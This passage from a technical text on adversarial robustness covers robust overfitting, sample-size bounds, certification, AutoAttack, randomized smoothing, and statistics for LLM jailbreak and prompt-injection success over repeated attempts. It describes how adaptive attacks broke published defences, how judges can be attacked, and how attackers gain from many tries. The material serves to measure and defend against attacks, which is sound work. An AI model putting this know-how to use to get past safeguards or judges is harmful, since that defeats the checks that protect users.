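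Longer training makes this worse. In ordinary deep learning, training until the network fits every example is common and rarely does harm. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that it does a great deal of harm when inputs are attacked. On CIFAR-10, the error rate on attacked test images fell to 43.2% about halfway through training, just after a scheduled cut in the size of the weight adjustments. It then climbed to 51.4% even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling, an effect they named robust overfitting. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, continued training of a published robust network raised the error rate from 62.7% to 85.5%.

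Stopping training early was the most effective remedy for overfitting. With 1,000 training images held back to choose the stopping point, a smaller CIFAR-10 network reached an error of 46.9%, close to its lowest error during training, 46.7%. None of the other common remedies, such as penalising large weights or blanking out patches of the training images, clearly did better. Larger networks had lower errors but also overfitted.

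Early stopping also accounts for much of the apparent progress in adversarial training since 2017. TRADES, a well-known variant, had a reported error of 43.4%, which seemed a large advance on the original method. When Rice and colleagues stopped the original method early, they got an error of 42.3% on the same architecture and against the same attack.

### An easy distribution that becomes harder under attack

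Schmidt and colleagues suspected that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were too few for robustness. To show that robustness can require more data, they analysed a distribution with two equally likely labels, +1 and −1. An input with label y is normally distributed around yμ, where μ is an unknown vector with n coordinates and length about √n. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ, a small constant times n^(1/4).

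A learner can average y·x over its training examples to get a weight vector w, then classify new inputs by the sign of w·x. Suppose n is a million, every coordinate of μ is 1 or −1, and σ = 15.8. With a single training example, w·x for a new input with label +1 averages about 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 250,000, so the classifier errs on about 1 input in 30,000.

Suppose the attacker can shift every coordinate by up to 0.25. By the dual-norm formula, this can lower the margin by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights. After one example, w is almost all noise, and its typical weight has size 12.6 instead of 1. The noise hardly affects ordinary inputs because its contributions mostly cancel, but the attacker can choose shifts that make every contribution lower the margin. The attack lowers a margin of about 1 million by about 3.2 million, so it succeeds almost every time.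 Averaging 25 examples reduces the noise fivefold, so the attack lowers the margin by only 660,000 and almost always fails.

If the attacker can shift each coordinate by r, where r is at most 1/4 and not too close to zero, averaging on the order of r²√n examples is enough. Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than a constant times r²√n/log n examples, any method's expected robust risk is at least (1 − 1/n)/2, hardly better than guessing.

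The proof draws μ at random and takes the best estimate of it from the sample. With little data, all the coordinates of this estimate are small enough that an attacker can subtract the estimate from every input with label +1 and add it to every input with label −1. To a learner who has only the sample, the two classes then have identical distributions, so any classifier it learns errs half the time on average. The attack depends on the training sample but not on the classifier, so it works against every learning method.

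This is consistent with the theorem that an attack raises the worst-case number of examples needed by at most a constant factor. Under that theorem, the number can be proportional to the VC dimension, which is 1,000,001 here. The Gaussian distribution takes only one example without the attack and a few dozen with it. So an attack can make an easy problem much harder, but not harder than the hardest ordinary problem. This matters for images because networks learn to classify ordinary images from far fewer examples than their VC dimension would suggest.

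Some distributions don't require these extra examples. In a second model from Schmidt and colleagues, every input coordinate is either 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples under attack, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of 1 and −1 undoes any shift smaller than 1 and can learn from a single example. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and building a similar rounding layer into a network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed, though the layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

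### Unlabeled and generated images

Additional training data can be unlabeled. The robust loss is at most the ordinary loss plus a loss for predictions that change under attack, and checking whether a prediction changes requires no label. TRADES uses a similar split, adding a penalty for such changes to the ordinary loss. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) exploit this through self-training in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They train an ordinary classifier on the labeled examples, use it to label the unlabeled ones, then train a robust classifier on all the examples.

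In the Gaussian model, they prove that this needs only as many labels as ordinary learning. The remaining examples can be unlabeled, and the number required is within a constant factor of what fully labeled learning would take. Wrong labels do limited damage. If a third of the labels are wrong, they partly cancel the correct ones in the average and leave about a third of the signal, but the noise still shrinks as the number of examples grows. Irrelevant inputs do more harm. If only a tenth of the unlabeled inputs belong to the task, the learner needs ten times as many relevant inputs as it would if all of them did.

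Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabeled images to CIFAR-10 and reached 62.5% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 55.4% for TRADES. Without robust training, self-training on the same images gave 96.4% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, replacing the guessed labels with the true ones raised accuracy by at most one percentage point.

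Researchers have since moved from collecting images to generating them with diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into pictures. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, report results for increasing numbers of generated images. They also introduce a technique that trains the classifier's internal representation of an attacked image to match a diffusion model's representation of the original. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent, with AutoAttack attacks of up to 8 out of 255. The last row, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, gives the number of training samples, which include some real images.

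| Generated images | Network | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.62 | 55.27 |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.12 | 63.35 |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44 | 67.31 |
| 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 50 million, with matched representations | ViT-B/2 | 95.13 | 72.03 |
| 500 million samples | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |

The networks differ in size and training time, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the extra images. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that CIFAR-10 was too small for accuracy much above 47% on attacked images. The diffusion models that generated the 1 to 50 million extra images were trained on no real data beyond the original 50,000 images. Generator and classifier together are therefore one learning method applied to those 50,000 images, and a lower bound like the one for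 the Gaussian model would apply to that method too. The original images must therefore have contained information about robust classification that earlier training failed to extract. Sample-size theorems don't explain the improvement, because generated images are not independent draws from D.

Scale alone will not close the remaining gap. The 2024 scaling study trained hundreds of networks and fitted their loss under attack with a formula of the form

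loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D here is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. Better images lower both B and E. With good images, the best way to spend more computing power is to increase N and D at roughly the same rate. Following this advice, a network with 79 million weights reached 71.59% under attack, better than an earlier one with 267 million weights and the same training budget. But the formula also predicts a ceiling near 90%, close to human accuracy on the attacked images. Reaching human level would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

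Performance is lower on larger photographs. For ImageNet, with perturbations half as large, Huang and colleagues report a best accuracy under attack of 56.42%, compared with 76.30% on clean images. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists low robust training error combined with high test error as a persistent problem.

The gap also appears when people adapt large pretrained models. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) tunes models that link images and text, and tests them on 11 datasets. Average accuracy under PGD was 27.48% on classes that appeared in the tuning data and 15.65% on new ones. Much of that drop is unrelated to the attack, since clean accuracy also fell, from 60.04% to 38.98%. New classes also change the distribution, and a guarantee for a fixed D does not cover that change.

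For language models, the choice of generated data matters at least as much as its quantity. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) used a diffusion language model to write prompts that might elicit harmful answers, then trained the target model to resist them. Robustness was 78% after training on the 16 prompts per topic most likely to work, and 39% after training on the 16 least likely. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites findings that larger language models are not consistently more robust, so a larger model is not a dependable substitute for well-chosen data.

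### When a robust classifier exists but is hard to find

Even with enough data, finding a robust classifier may take too much computation. In 2019 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues constructed a classification task that a simple linear classifier solves when there is no attacker. A moderate sample contains enough information to identify a robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm can find one if it uses the data only through estimated averages over D, known as statistical queries. Many, but not all, standard learning methods can work this way. For algorithms limited to statistical queries, the result needs no unproved assumption.

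The same year, Akshay Degwekar and colleagues extended the result to all efficient algorithms, but under cryptographic assumptions. One of their constructions needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. They also prove the converse, that any task of this kind would yield cryptographic tools. Garg and colleagues proved a similar converse for computational risk.

These results do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, which AI systems refuted in October 2026. The NP-hardness of finding the worst perturbation of a ReLU network does not depend on it either. That hardness still rules out a polynomial-time method unless P equals NP, but it is no longer a reason to expect the search to take exponential time.

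Linear classifiers are much easier. If some linear classifier withstands every attack on the training sample, a learner can find one by choosing w and b so that

y(w·x + b) − r‖w‖_* ≥ 1

for every training example. Any classifier with positive margins under attack meets this condition after rescaling. The permitted values of w and b form a convex set, and for the usual norms standard methods find a point in it quickly. Since linear classifiers on n coordinates need only on the order of n examples, robust learning is efficient here in both data and computation. In 2020 Montasser, Surbhi Goel and colleagues showed that it remains efficient when random noise flips some of the labels.

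With arbitrary label errors, minimising the number of mistakes is NP-hard for linear classifiers even without an attacker. In 2019, Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and Pasin Manurangsi therefore studied an approximate goal for inputs of length at most 1. The learner must output a linear classifier whose ordinary risk is at most a constant times the lowest robust risk under Euclidean attacks of size r, plus a small ε. Their algorithm takes time roughly exponential in 1/r², and they proved that no algorithm could be substantially faster if the Exponential Time Hypothesis held. That lower bound is no longer supported, so a much faster algorithm may exist.

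## Measuring the robust risk of a trained model

We estimate a trained classifier's ordinary risk by counting its errors on held-out examples. Its robust risk is harder to estimate, because for each test example (x, y) we need to know whether any input in U(x) fools h. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that determining this exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks when U(x) is a ball in one of the usual norms. In practice, we can usually only bound the robust risk from below and above.

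### A lower and an upper estimate

The risk under an attack never exceeds the robust risk, so the share of test examples on which an attack succeeds estimates a lower bound on the robust risk. A better attack might succeed on more examples. The same is true for language models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* shows that the attack success rate approaches the risk under a fixed family of attacks as the test set grows, so subtracting this rate from 1 can only overstate robustness.

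A certificate is a proof that no input in U(x) changes h's answer. If that answer is y, the robust loss is 0. Exact methods determine whether any input in U(x) changes the answer, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, report that none had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (the outputs of individual units). Conservative methods scale better. Some compute, for each layer of the network, a region that contains every output the inputs in U(x) could produce there. This region is usually larger than necessary, so these methods may fail to certify an example that is safe. The share of test examples without a certified correct answer is therefore an upper estimate of the robust risk.

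Suppose that there are 10,000 test examples. An attack succeeds on 2,900 of them, including those that h gets wrong without any alteration, and certificates cover 5,500 correct answers. The other 1,600 are undecided, so the average robust loss on the test set is between 0.29 and 0.45. As long as we fixed h before drawing the test set, Hoeffding's inequality applies to its robust loss. With probability at least 95%, the average is within

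√( ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 10,000) ) ≈ 0.0136

of the robust risk. With joint confidence 95%, the robust risk is therefore between about 0.276 and 0.464.

Most of the interval's width comes from the undecided examples. With a million test examples and the same shares, the statistical error would fall to 0.0014, but the interval would still run from 0.289 to 0.451. Only a better attack or a better proof could narrow the interval much further.

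The two estimates can also be very close. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked an existing MNIST network trained to be easy to certify. It kept 93.96% accuracy under attack, and certificates covered 93.32% of the test images. That left only 64 of the 10,000 images undecided, so the statistical error here is larger than the error from undecided images.

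### Many attacks, but only one model

We can run several attacks and count an example as broken if any of them succeeds, because one fooling input proves that the robust loss on that example is 1, however we found it. We don't need a statistical correction for the number of attacks, because the interval depends on chance only through the average robust loss on the test set, which is the same whatever attacks we try. For the same reason, we can design a new attack after seeing where the earlier ones failed.

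Combining attacks can greatly lower a model's measured robust accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested had 89.48% accuracy under one attack and 0% under another. A second network had 20.44% under the strongest single attack, but 18.50% when they counted an example as an error if any attack broke it.

This reasoning requires every fooling input to lie in U(x) and the classifier to be deterministic. A classifier whose answers are partly random will eventually make a mistake if we query it often enough, so Croce and Hein averaged results over five runs for such classifiers.

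If we measure 100 models on the test set and keep the one with the lowest measured risk, the interval for a single fixed model no longer applies, just as it doesn't apply to the hypothesis that ERM picks. A union bound over 100 models raises the statistical error from 0.0136 to 0.0204, but it covers only models fixed in advance. If researchers adjust each new model after seeing the last one's score, the bound has to cover every model they could have ended up with, which can be far more than they tested. Selecting models on separate data is safer, as Rice and colleagues did for early stopping.

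### Defences that failed against adapted attacks

A weak attack can make the lower estimate far too low. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their developers had argued, but not proved, that the defences resisted attackers with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the gradient no longer led an attack to inputs that fooled the network, although such inputs still existed.

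Attacks adapted to these seven defences broke six completely and one partially, while staying within the perturbation limits in the original papers. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the defences, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the other three. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients, kept 47% accuracy.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. For example, an attacker who can't see the network may do better than one who can, or random sampling may find fooling inputs that a gradient search misses. Another sign is accuracy that stays above zero when the attacker can change the image without limit, because such an attacker could replace the image entirely. Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as evidence that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives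 a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out that the list doesn't cover every case, so a defence can pass the check and still be vulnerable.

By 2020, developers were testing nearly all new defences with adaptive attacks, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented all 13 defences they selected from leading conferences, using only known techniques. For most of the defences, their attacks reduced accuracy under attack to that of a baseline model. The developers of 12 defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the developers of the remaining one did not reply.

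Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence had needed its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests this by asking language models to break published image defences on their own. Success is easy to verify by measuring accuracy on the altered images. *AutoAdvExBench* describes the task as hard but not intractable for the models of early 2025, so the earlier conclusion may not last.

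### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a minimum test that every new defence should face. It has no settings to tune and runs four attacks, each on the examples that the previous ones failed to break:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximises cross-entropy;
- the same search with a different loss;
- a search for the smallest alteration that changes the answer;
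- a random search that uses the network's output scores but no gradients.

The second loss is included because a cross-entropy attack can fail against a very confident network. Suppose a network gives three labels the scores 5, 3 and 1, and the first is correct. The cross-entropy is 0.14. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the network's answers, but the cross-entropy becomes so small that a computer rounds its gradient to zero. In its basic form, the second loss divides the correct label's lead over the best other label by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, then changes the sign. This gives −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 before and after the multiplication.

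AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the originally reported figure for all but one of 49 published deterministic models. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. It was smaller for established methods. Carmon and colleagues' network fell from a reported 62.5% to 59.5%, and Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network fell from 58% to 53.4%.

RobustBench, launched in 2020, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its maintainers run the tests themselves, flag results that may be unreliable, and list a lower accuracy if any other attack produces one. To make a standard test meaningful, they exclude networks that have zero gradients, answer at random or run an optimisation for each input. Croce and colleagues explain that such features often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. RobustBench also accepts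 models with provable robustness, but it ranks them by accuracy under attack too.

For CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 out of 255, the top network in 2021 had 66.56% accuracy. The scaling study reached 73.71% in 2024, which is still higher than Huang and colleagues' best result from 2026. All these figures are upper estimates of robust accuracy from the same 10,000 test images. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound give a statistical error of 2.1 percentage points for 120 models fixed in advance, while the top two entries in 2021 were only 0.7 points apart. Comparing two models directly on the same images can detect smaller differences, but it doesn't remove the effect of years of selecting models on those images.

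*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that the test is unrealistically strong, because simple detectors can recognise nearly all the altered images. This objection matters if the attacker doesn't know about the detector. But the paper's attacks were not designed to avoid detection, and Tramèr and colleagues circumvented several defences that rely on detection. A detector is part of the defence, so an evaluation should attack the detector and the classifier together.

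### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify networks of any size. It starts from an ordinary classifier f and builds a smoothed classifier g, which returns the label that f is most likely to give after we add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate:

g(x) = the label c with the highest Pr over noise e of [ f(x + e) = c ].

Cohen and colleagues prove that if f gives the top label with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then g gives the same answer at every input closer to x than

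R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

in Euclidean distance. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof compares the noisy copies of x with those of an altered input x′. The two distributions overlap, so f cannot give a label often on one and very rarely on the other. The worst case is a linear f whose boundary is perpendicular to the move from x to x′. For this f, the probability of the top label falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ), where s is the length of the move. In the example, a move of 0.5 lowers it from 90% to 61%, and a move of 0.64 to 50%. The total-variation argument that Ahmadi and colleagues use would guarantee only 52% for the move of 0.5.

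We cannot certify a larger radius from p alone, because the base classifier could be the linear f. For other base classifiers, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true one. Cohen and colleagues construct a smoothed classifier that gives the same answer everywhere, yet the formula certifies only an arbitrarily small radius at one input.

For a neural network, we can't calculate p exactly, so we estimate it by running f on many noisy copies of x. Cohen and colleagues use 100 copies to guess the top label, then 100,000 new copies to compute a lower confidence limit on its probability, which they use in place of p. If the limit is not above one half, they issue no certificate. Reusing the first 100 copies to compute the limit would bias it upward, because the most common label in a sample tends to look more common there than it is. Selecting models on test data creates the same problem.

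This sampling adds a second failure probability, α, which bounds the chance that the noise draws lead to a false certificate and is separate from the chance that the test set is unrepresentative. Cohen and colleagues set α = 0.001 for each input, so the expected number of false certificates among 10,000 test images is at most ten. Suppose the 5,500 certificates in the earlier example came from smoothing. A theorem in the same paper then implies that, with 99% probability over the noise, at least 54.84% of the test examples are correct and safe. The upper end of the interval for the robust risk rises only from 0.464 to 0.465, and the joint confidence falls from 95% to 94%.

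The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 get the same label, the lower limit on p is 0.99993, which gives R = 3.81σ. With σ = 0.25, no radius above 0.95 can be certified. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that Cohen and colleagues' networks classified correctly with a certificate of at least the given radius. The radii are measured with each colour value scaled from 0 to 1.

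| Noise σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 77 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 43 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 34 | 22 | 14 |

On ImageNet, the smoothed networks had certificates for 49% of images at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. But the leaderboard's limit of 8 out of 255 per colour value allows changes of Euclidean length up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image. At that radius, these networks would have certificates for at most 14% of images, so smoothing gives a very loose upper estimate of the risk for this perturbation set.

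The certificate also applies to g itself, but a program can only estimate g's answer from a limited number of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues' program abstains when the vote is too close. It abstained on 12% of ImageNet test images with 100 copies per image, and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can't change g's answer, but can make the vote close enough that the program often abstains.

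### A certificate, a test and a training guarantee

Certificates, test-set intervals and the training guarantees of learning theory all limit what an attacker can do, but they apply to different things.

| | Certificate | Test-set interval | Training guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | one input to one model | one model, on average over D | a training method |
| Limits | how far the input can move without changing the answer | the robust risk, from below and above | the robust risk, relative to the best in the class |
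| Source of chance | none for an exact proof, the noise draws for smoothing | the draw of the test set | the draw of the training sample |
| Failure probability in the examples | 0 or 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

A certificate is useful even when the attacker has already altered the input. If the attacker can move an input by at most 0.3 and the certified radius around the received input is 0.64, the classifier would have given the original input the same answer. But as AIhub's *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020) explains, the certificate guarantees only that the output won't change, so the output could still be wrong. We can check both stability and correctness only on labeled test examples.

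A test-set interval accounts for correctness, and it holds regardless of how the model was trained, provided the test examples are fresh draws from D. It can't show which future inputs are vulnerable. Some bounds, such as Campi and colleagues', give similar information about one model from its training data alone.

A training guarantee holds before the sample is drawn, but we can't get a numerical bound on the robust risk from it unless we know how well the best hypothesis in the class performs. If the training sample is misleading, testing the classifier on attacked new examples can reveal the failure, but only if the attack is strong enough to find inputs that fool the classifier.

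## Repeated attempts and language models

Tests of language models mostly report how often an attack succeeds. As with image classifiers, this rate only estimates a lower bound on the worst-case risk. There are two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model gives harmful help it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working for someone else.

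| Formal part | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Input x | a harmful request | a task and the documents it requires |
| Altered input z | the request in other words | the same documents with planted text |
| Correct answer y | a refusal | the user's task and nothing else |
| Loss | 1 if a judge calls the answer harmful | 1 if the model carries out the planted instruction |
| Risk under attack A | attack success rate | attack success rate |

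The judge is usually another language model.

Several of these parts are much vaguer for text than for images. An image benchmark can limit each colour value to a change of 8 out of 255, but there is no agreed rule for which rewordings of a request belong to U(x). A reworded request may share no words with the original, and enough rewording turns it into a different request. The robust risk is undefined until someone chooses the perturbation sets.

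Researchers also assemble the test cases rather than sampling them from what people send to the model. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu et al., 2026) used 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Even if these were independent draws from real use, Hoeffding's inequality would only bound the statistical error at almost 11 percentage points with 95% confidence.

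A language model usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so it may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. Setting the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero does not always remove it. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts to two commercial models ten times each at temperature zero. Repeated answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When answers are random, a loss that equals 1 whenever failure is possible is nearly useless, because almost every answer has some tiny probability. A more informative measure also specifies how many times the attacker may try.

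### Why the first attempt says little about the hundredth

Let θ be the chance that one attempt succeeds on a given test case. If attempts are independent, the share of cases on which at least one of N attempts succeeds is on average

ASR@N = E over test cases of [ 1 − (1 − θ)^N ].

ASR@1 is the average of θ, and very different sets of cases can have the same average. ASR@1 is 1% in every row of this table.

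| Chances of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every case | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 2% on half the cases, 0 on the rest | 1% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| 100% on one case in a hundred, 0 on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For a given average one-attempt success rate, ASR@N is highest when every case has the same chance of success, because further attempts on a case add nothing once one has succeeded. A one-attempt rate of 1% can therefore lead to an ASR@100 anywhere from 1% to 63%.

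In practice, an attack's chance of success varies widely between cases. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for that older model on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance in every case, 100 attempts would have succeeded in 99% of cases.

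The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts, so comparing them on single attempts can mislead a developer about which one to prepare for. Feng and colleagues found that the Augmentation attack had a lower one-attempt success rate against GPT-4.1-mini than the ADV-LLM attack, but overtook it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, Augmentation had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%.

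### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Running 1,000 attempts on every test case is expensive, so Feng and colleagues predict the result from fewer. They assume that θ varies across cases according to a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and an average of α/(α + β). Averaging (1 − θ)^N over this distribution gives the share of cases that survive N attempts. For large N, this leads to the scaling law

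ASR@N ≈ 1 − ( Γ(α + β) / Γ(β) )·N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

The power of N comes from the hardest cases. N attempts will probably break a case whose θ is well above 1/N and will probably miss one whose θ is well below it. Under a Beta distribution, the share of cases with θ below 1/N shrinks like N^(−α), so the survivors shrink at the same rate. A larger α means that risk grows faster with repetition. (One passage in the paper says the reverse, but its formulas do not.)

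Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation, which gives an average success chance of 9.1% per attempt. With these values, the attacker has succeeded on about 74% of cases after 100 attempts and about 89% after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts reduces the share of unbroken cases to about 40% of what it was. If every case had the same 9.1% chance, 100 attempts would break practically all of them.

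To fit the model, Feng and colleagues make n attempts on each case and choose the α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most likely. Their best predictor then uses the measured ASR@n as a starting point:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)·(n/N)^α.

The baseline they compare it with estimates each θ separately, as the share of the n attempts that succeeded, and puts these estimates into the formula for ASR@N. This method wrongly treats any case with no successes so far as unbreakable. A case with θ = 0.3% has a 74% chance of surviving 100 attempts, but 1,000 attempts break it 95% of the time.

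The experiment covered 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models and two judges. The scaling law predicted ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. Its largest error was about 6 points, where it predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%, while the baseline predicted 67.0% for the same combination. The baseline never overestimated the risk, so a developer who relied on it would usually have been too optimistic.

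The law can also be used to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. In three combinations, succeeding on 95% of requests took 484, 320 and 223 attempts. The predictions, based on 200 attempts, were about 466, 382 and 197. These estimates are useful, though they don't extrapolate far beyond the attempts already made.

A prediction of this kind is not a bound, because it assumes that the chances of a successful attack follow a Beta distribution. That distribution has no cases with zero chance, so the formula predicts that every model eventually fails on every test case. This would be wrong for the second row of the table above, where success stops at 50%. Making 100 attempts per case would not settle the matter, since they cannot distinguish a chance of zero from one in 10,000. The confidence intervals that Feng and colleagues derive also depend on the Beta assumption. The value of α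 describes only one combination of attack, model, judge and test cases. An attacker who learns from each refusal violates the assumption of independent attempts and may do much better than the curve predicts.

### Errors by the judge

All these success rates depend on the judge. For the same attack on Llama-3.1-8B, Feng and colleagues measured an ASR@1000 of 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other. This 9.6-point difference is almost six times the mean prediction error.

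Repeated attempts make the judge's false alarms more serious. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, independently each time. After 1,000 attempts per test case, the judge will have flagged at least one answer in 63% of the test cases. A judge accurate enough for single attempts can therefore be useless for measuring ASR@1000 unless someone checks the answers it flags.

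Monteuuis and colleagues measured how much randomness in the judge affects jailbreak success rates. They ran four attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two safety classifiers as judges. When they counted a jailbreak only if ten verdicts in a row were "harmful", success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to zero. Under the ten-verdict rule, one attack succeeded 32% of the time at a judge temperature of 1, compared with 86% at zero.

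They conclude that single verdicts inflate success rates. This is likely for borderline answers, but the stricter rule can also discard real successes. A judge that recognises a truly harmful answer 90% of the time does so ten times in a row only 35% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero makes verdicts repeatable but not necessarily correct. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the paper describes its test set as 10 prompts in one place and 1,000 in another.

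A 2026 study by Leo Schwinn and others, which Monteuuis and colleagues cite, found that language-model judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip when rating safety under attack. Attacks can also target the judges. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports attacks that succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against a small model, Gemma-3-4B, acting as a judge. A majority vote of seven different models reduced this to 19.3%. This vote has no bound on its robust risk, unlike the votes over robust ERM hypotheses. The classical theorem on majority votes requires independent voters who are right more than half the time, and Gemma-3-4B does not meet the second condition.

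### Counting computation instead of attempts

One attempt can take far more computation than another. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, therefore plot success against the number of arithmetic operations an attack uses. For each permitted number of steps, up to ten, they record the share of cases in which the attack has succeeded so far and the average number of operations used per case. The resulting risk-compute curve shows how much computation an attacker needs to reach, say, 50% success.

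The table compares a gradient-based attack, which needs access to the model's weights, with an attack that uses ready-made templates. The test cases are 200 requests from HarmBench. Computation is given in trillions of operations per case.

| Model | Gradient attack: cost of 50% success | Gradient attack: success within 10 steps | Template attack: cost of 50% success | Template attack: success within 10 steps |
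|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | not reached | 31% | 52.4 | 50% |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 503.6 | 54% | 25.7 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached | 36% | 21.2 | 86% |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189.0 | 67% | 24.5 | 83% |

The gradient attack takes 20 times as much effort on the large Qwen2.5 model as on the small one, but the template attack takes only 2.8 times as much. An attacker can choose the easier attack, so the second figure matters more for security. The later stages of Tulu's training made it easier to break than it was after supervised fine-tuning. Extra safety training made the template attack on Qwen3 slightly harder, but it made the gradient attack more successful.

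Averages over all requests can also hide weak spots. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the cost of breaking a single model varied by up to about a factor of five between categories of harm.

"Not reached" means only that ten steps weren't enough. A risk-compute curve covers one attack, unlike the computational risk of Garg and colleagues, which covers every efficient attacker. A better attack could reach the same risk with less compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and others in which adaptive attacks bypassed 12 recent defences, with success rates above 90% for most of them, although the rates originally reported were near zero.

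### What developers publish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, gives success rates for prompt injection after several attempts. Gray Swan ran the test, which has 37 scenarios and 1,804 planted texts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

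The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others had rates between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's figures are based on five successes in 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the one-attempt rate would be about 0.02% to 0.16%.

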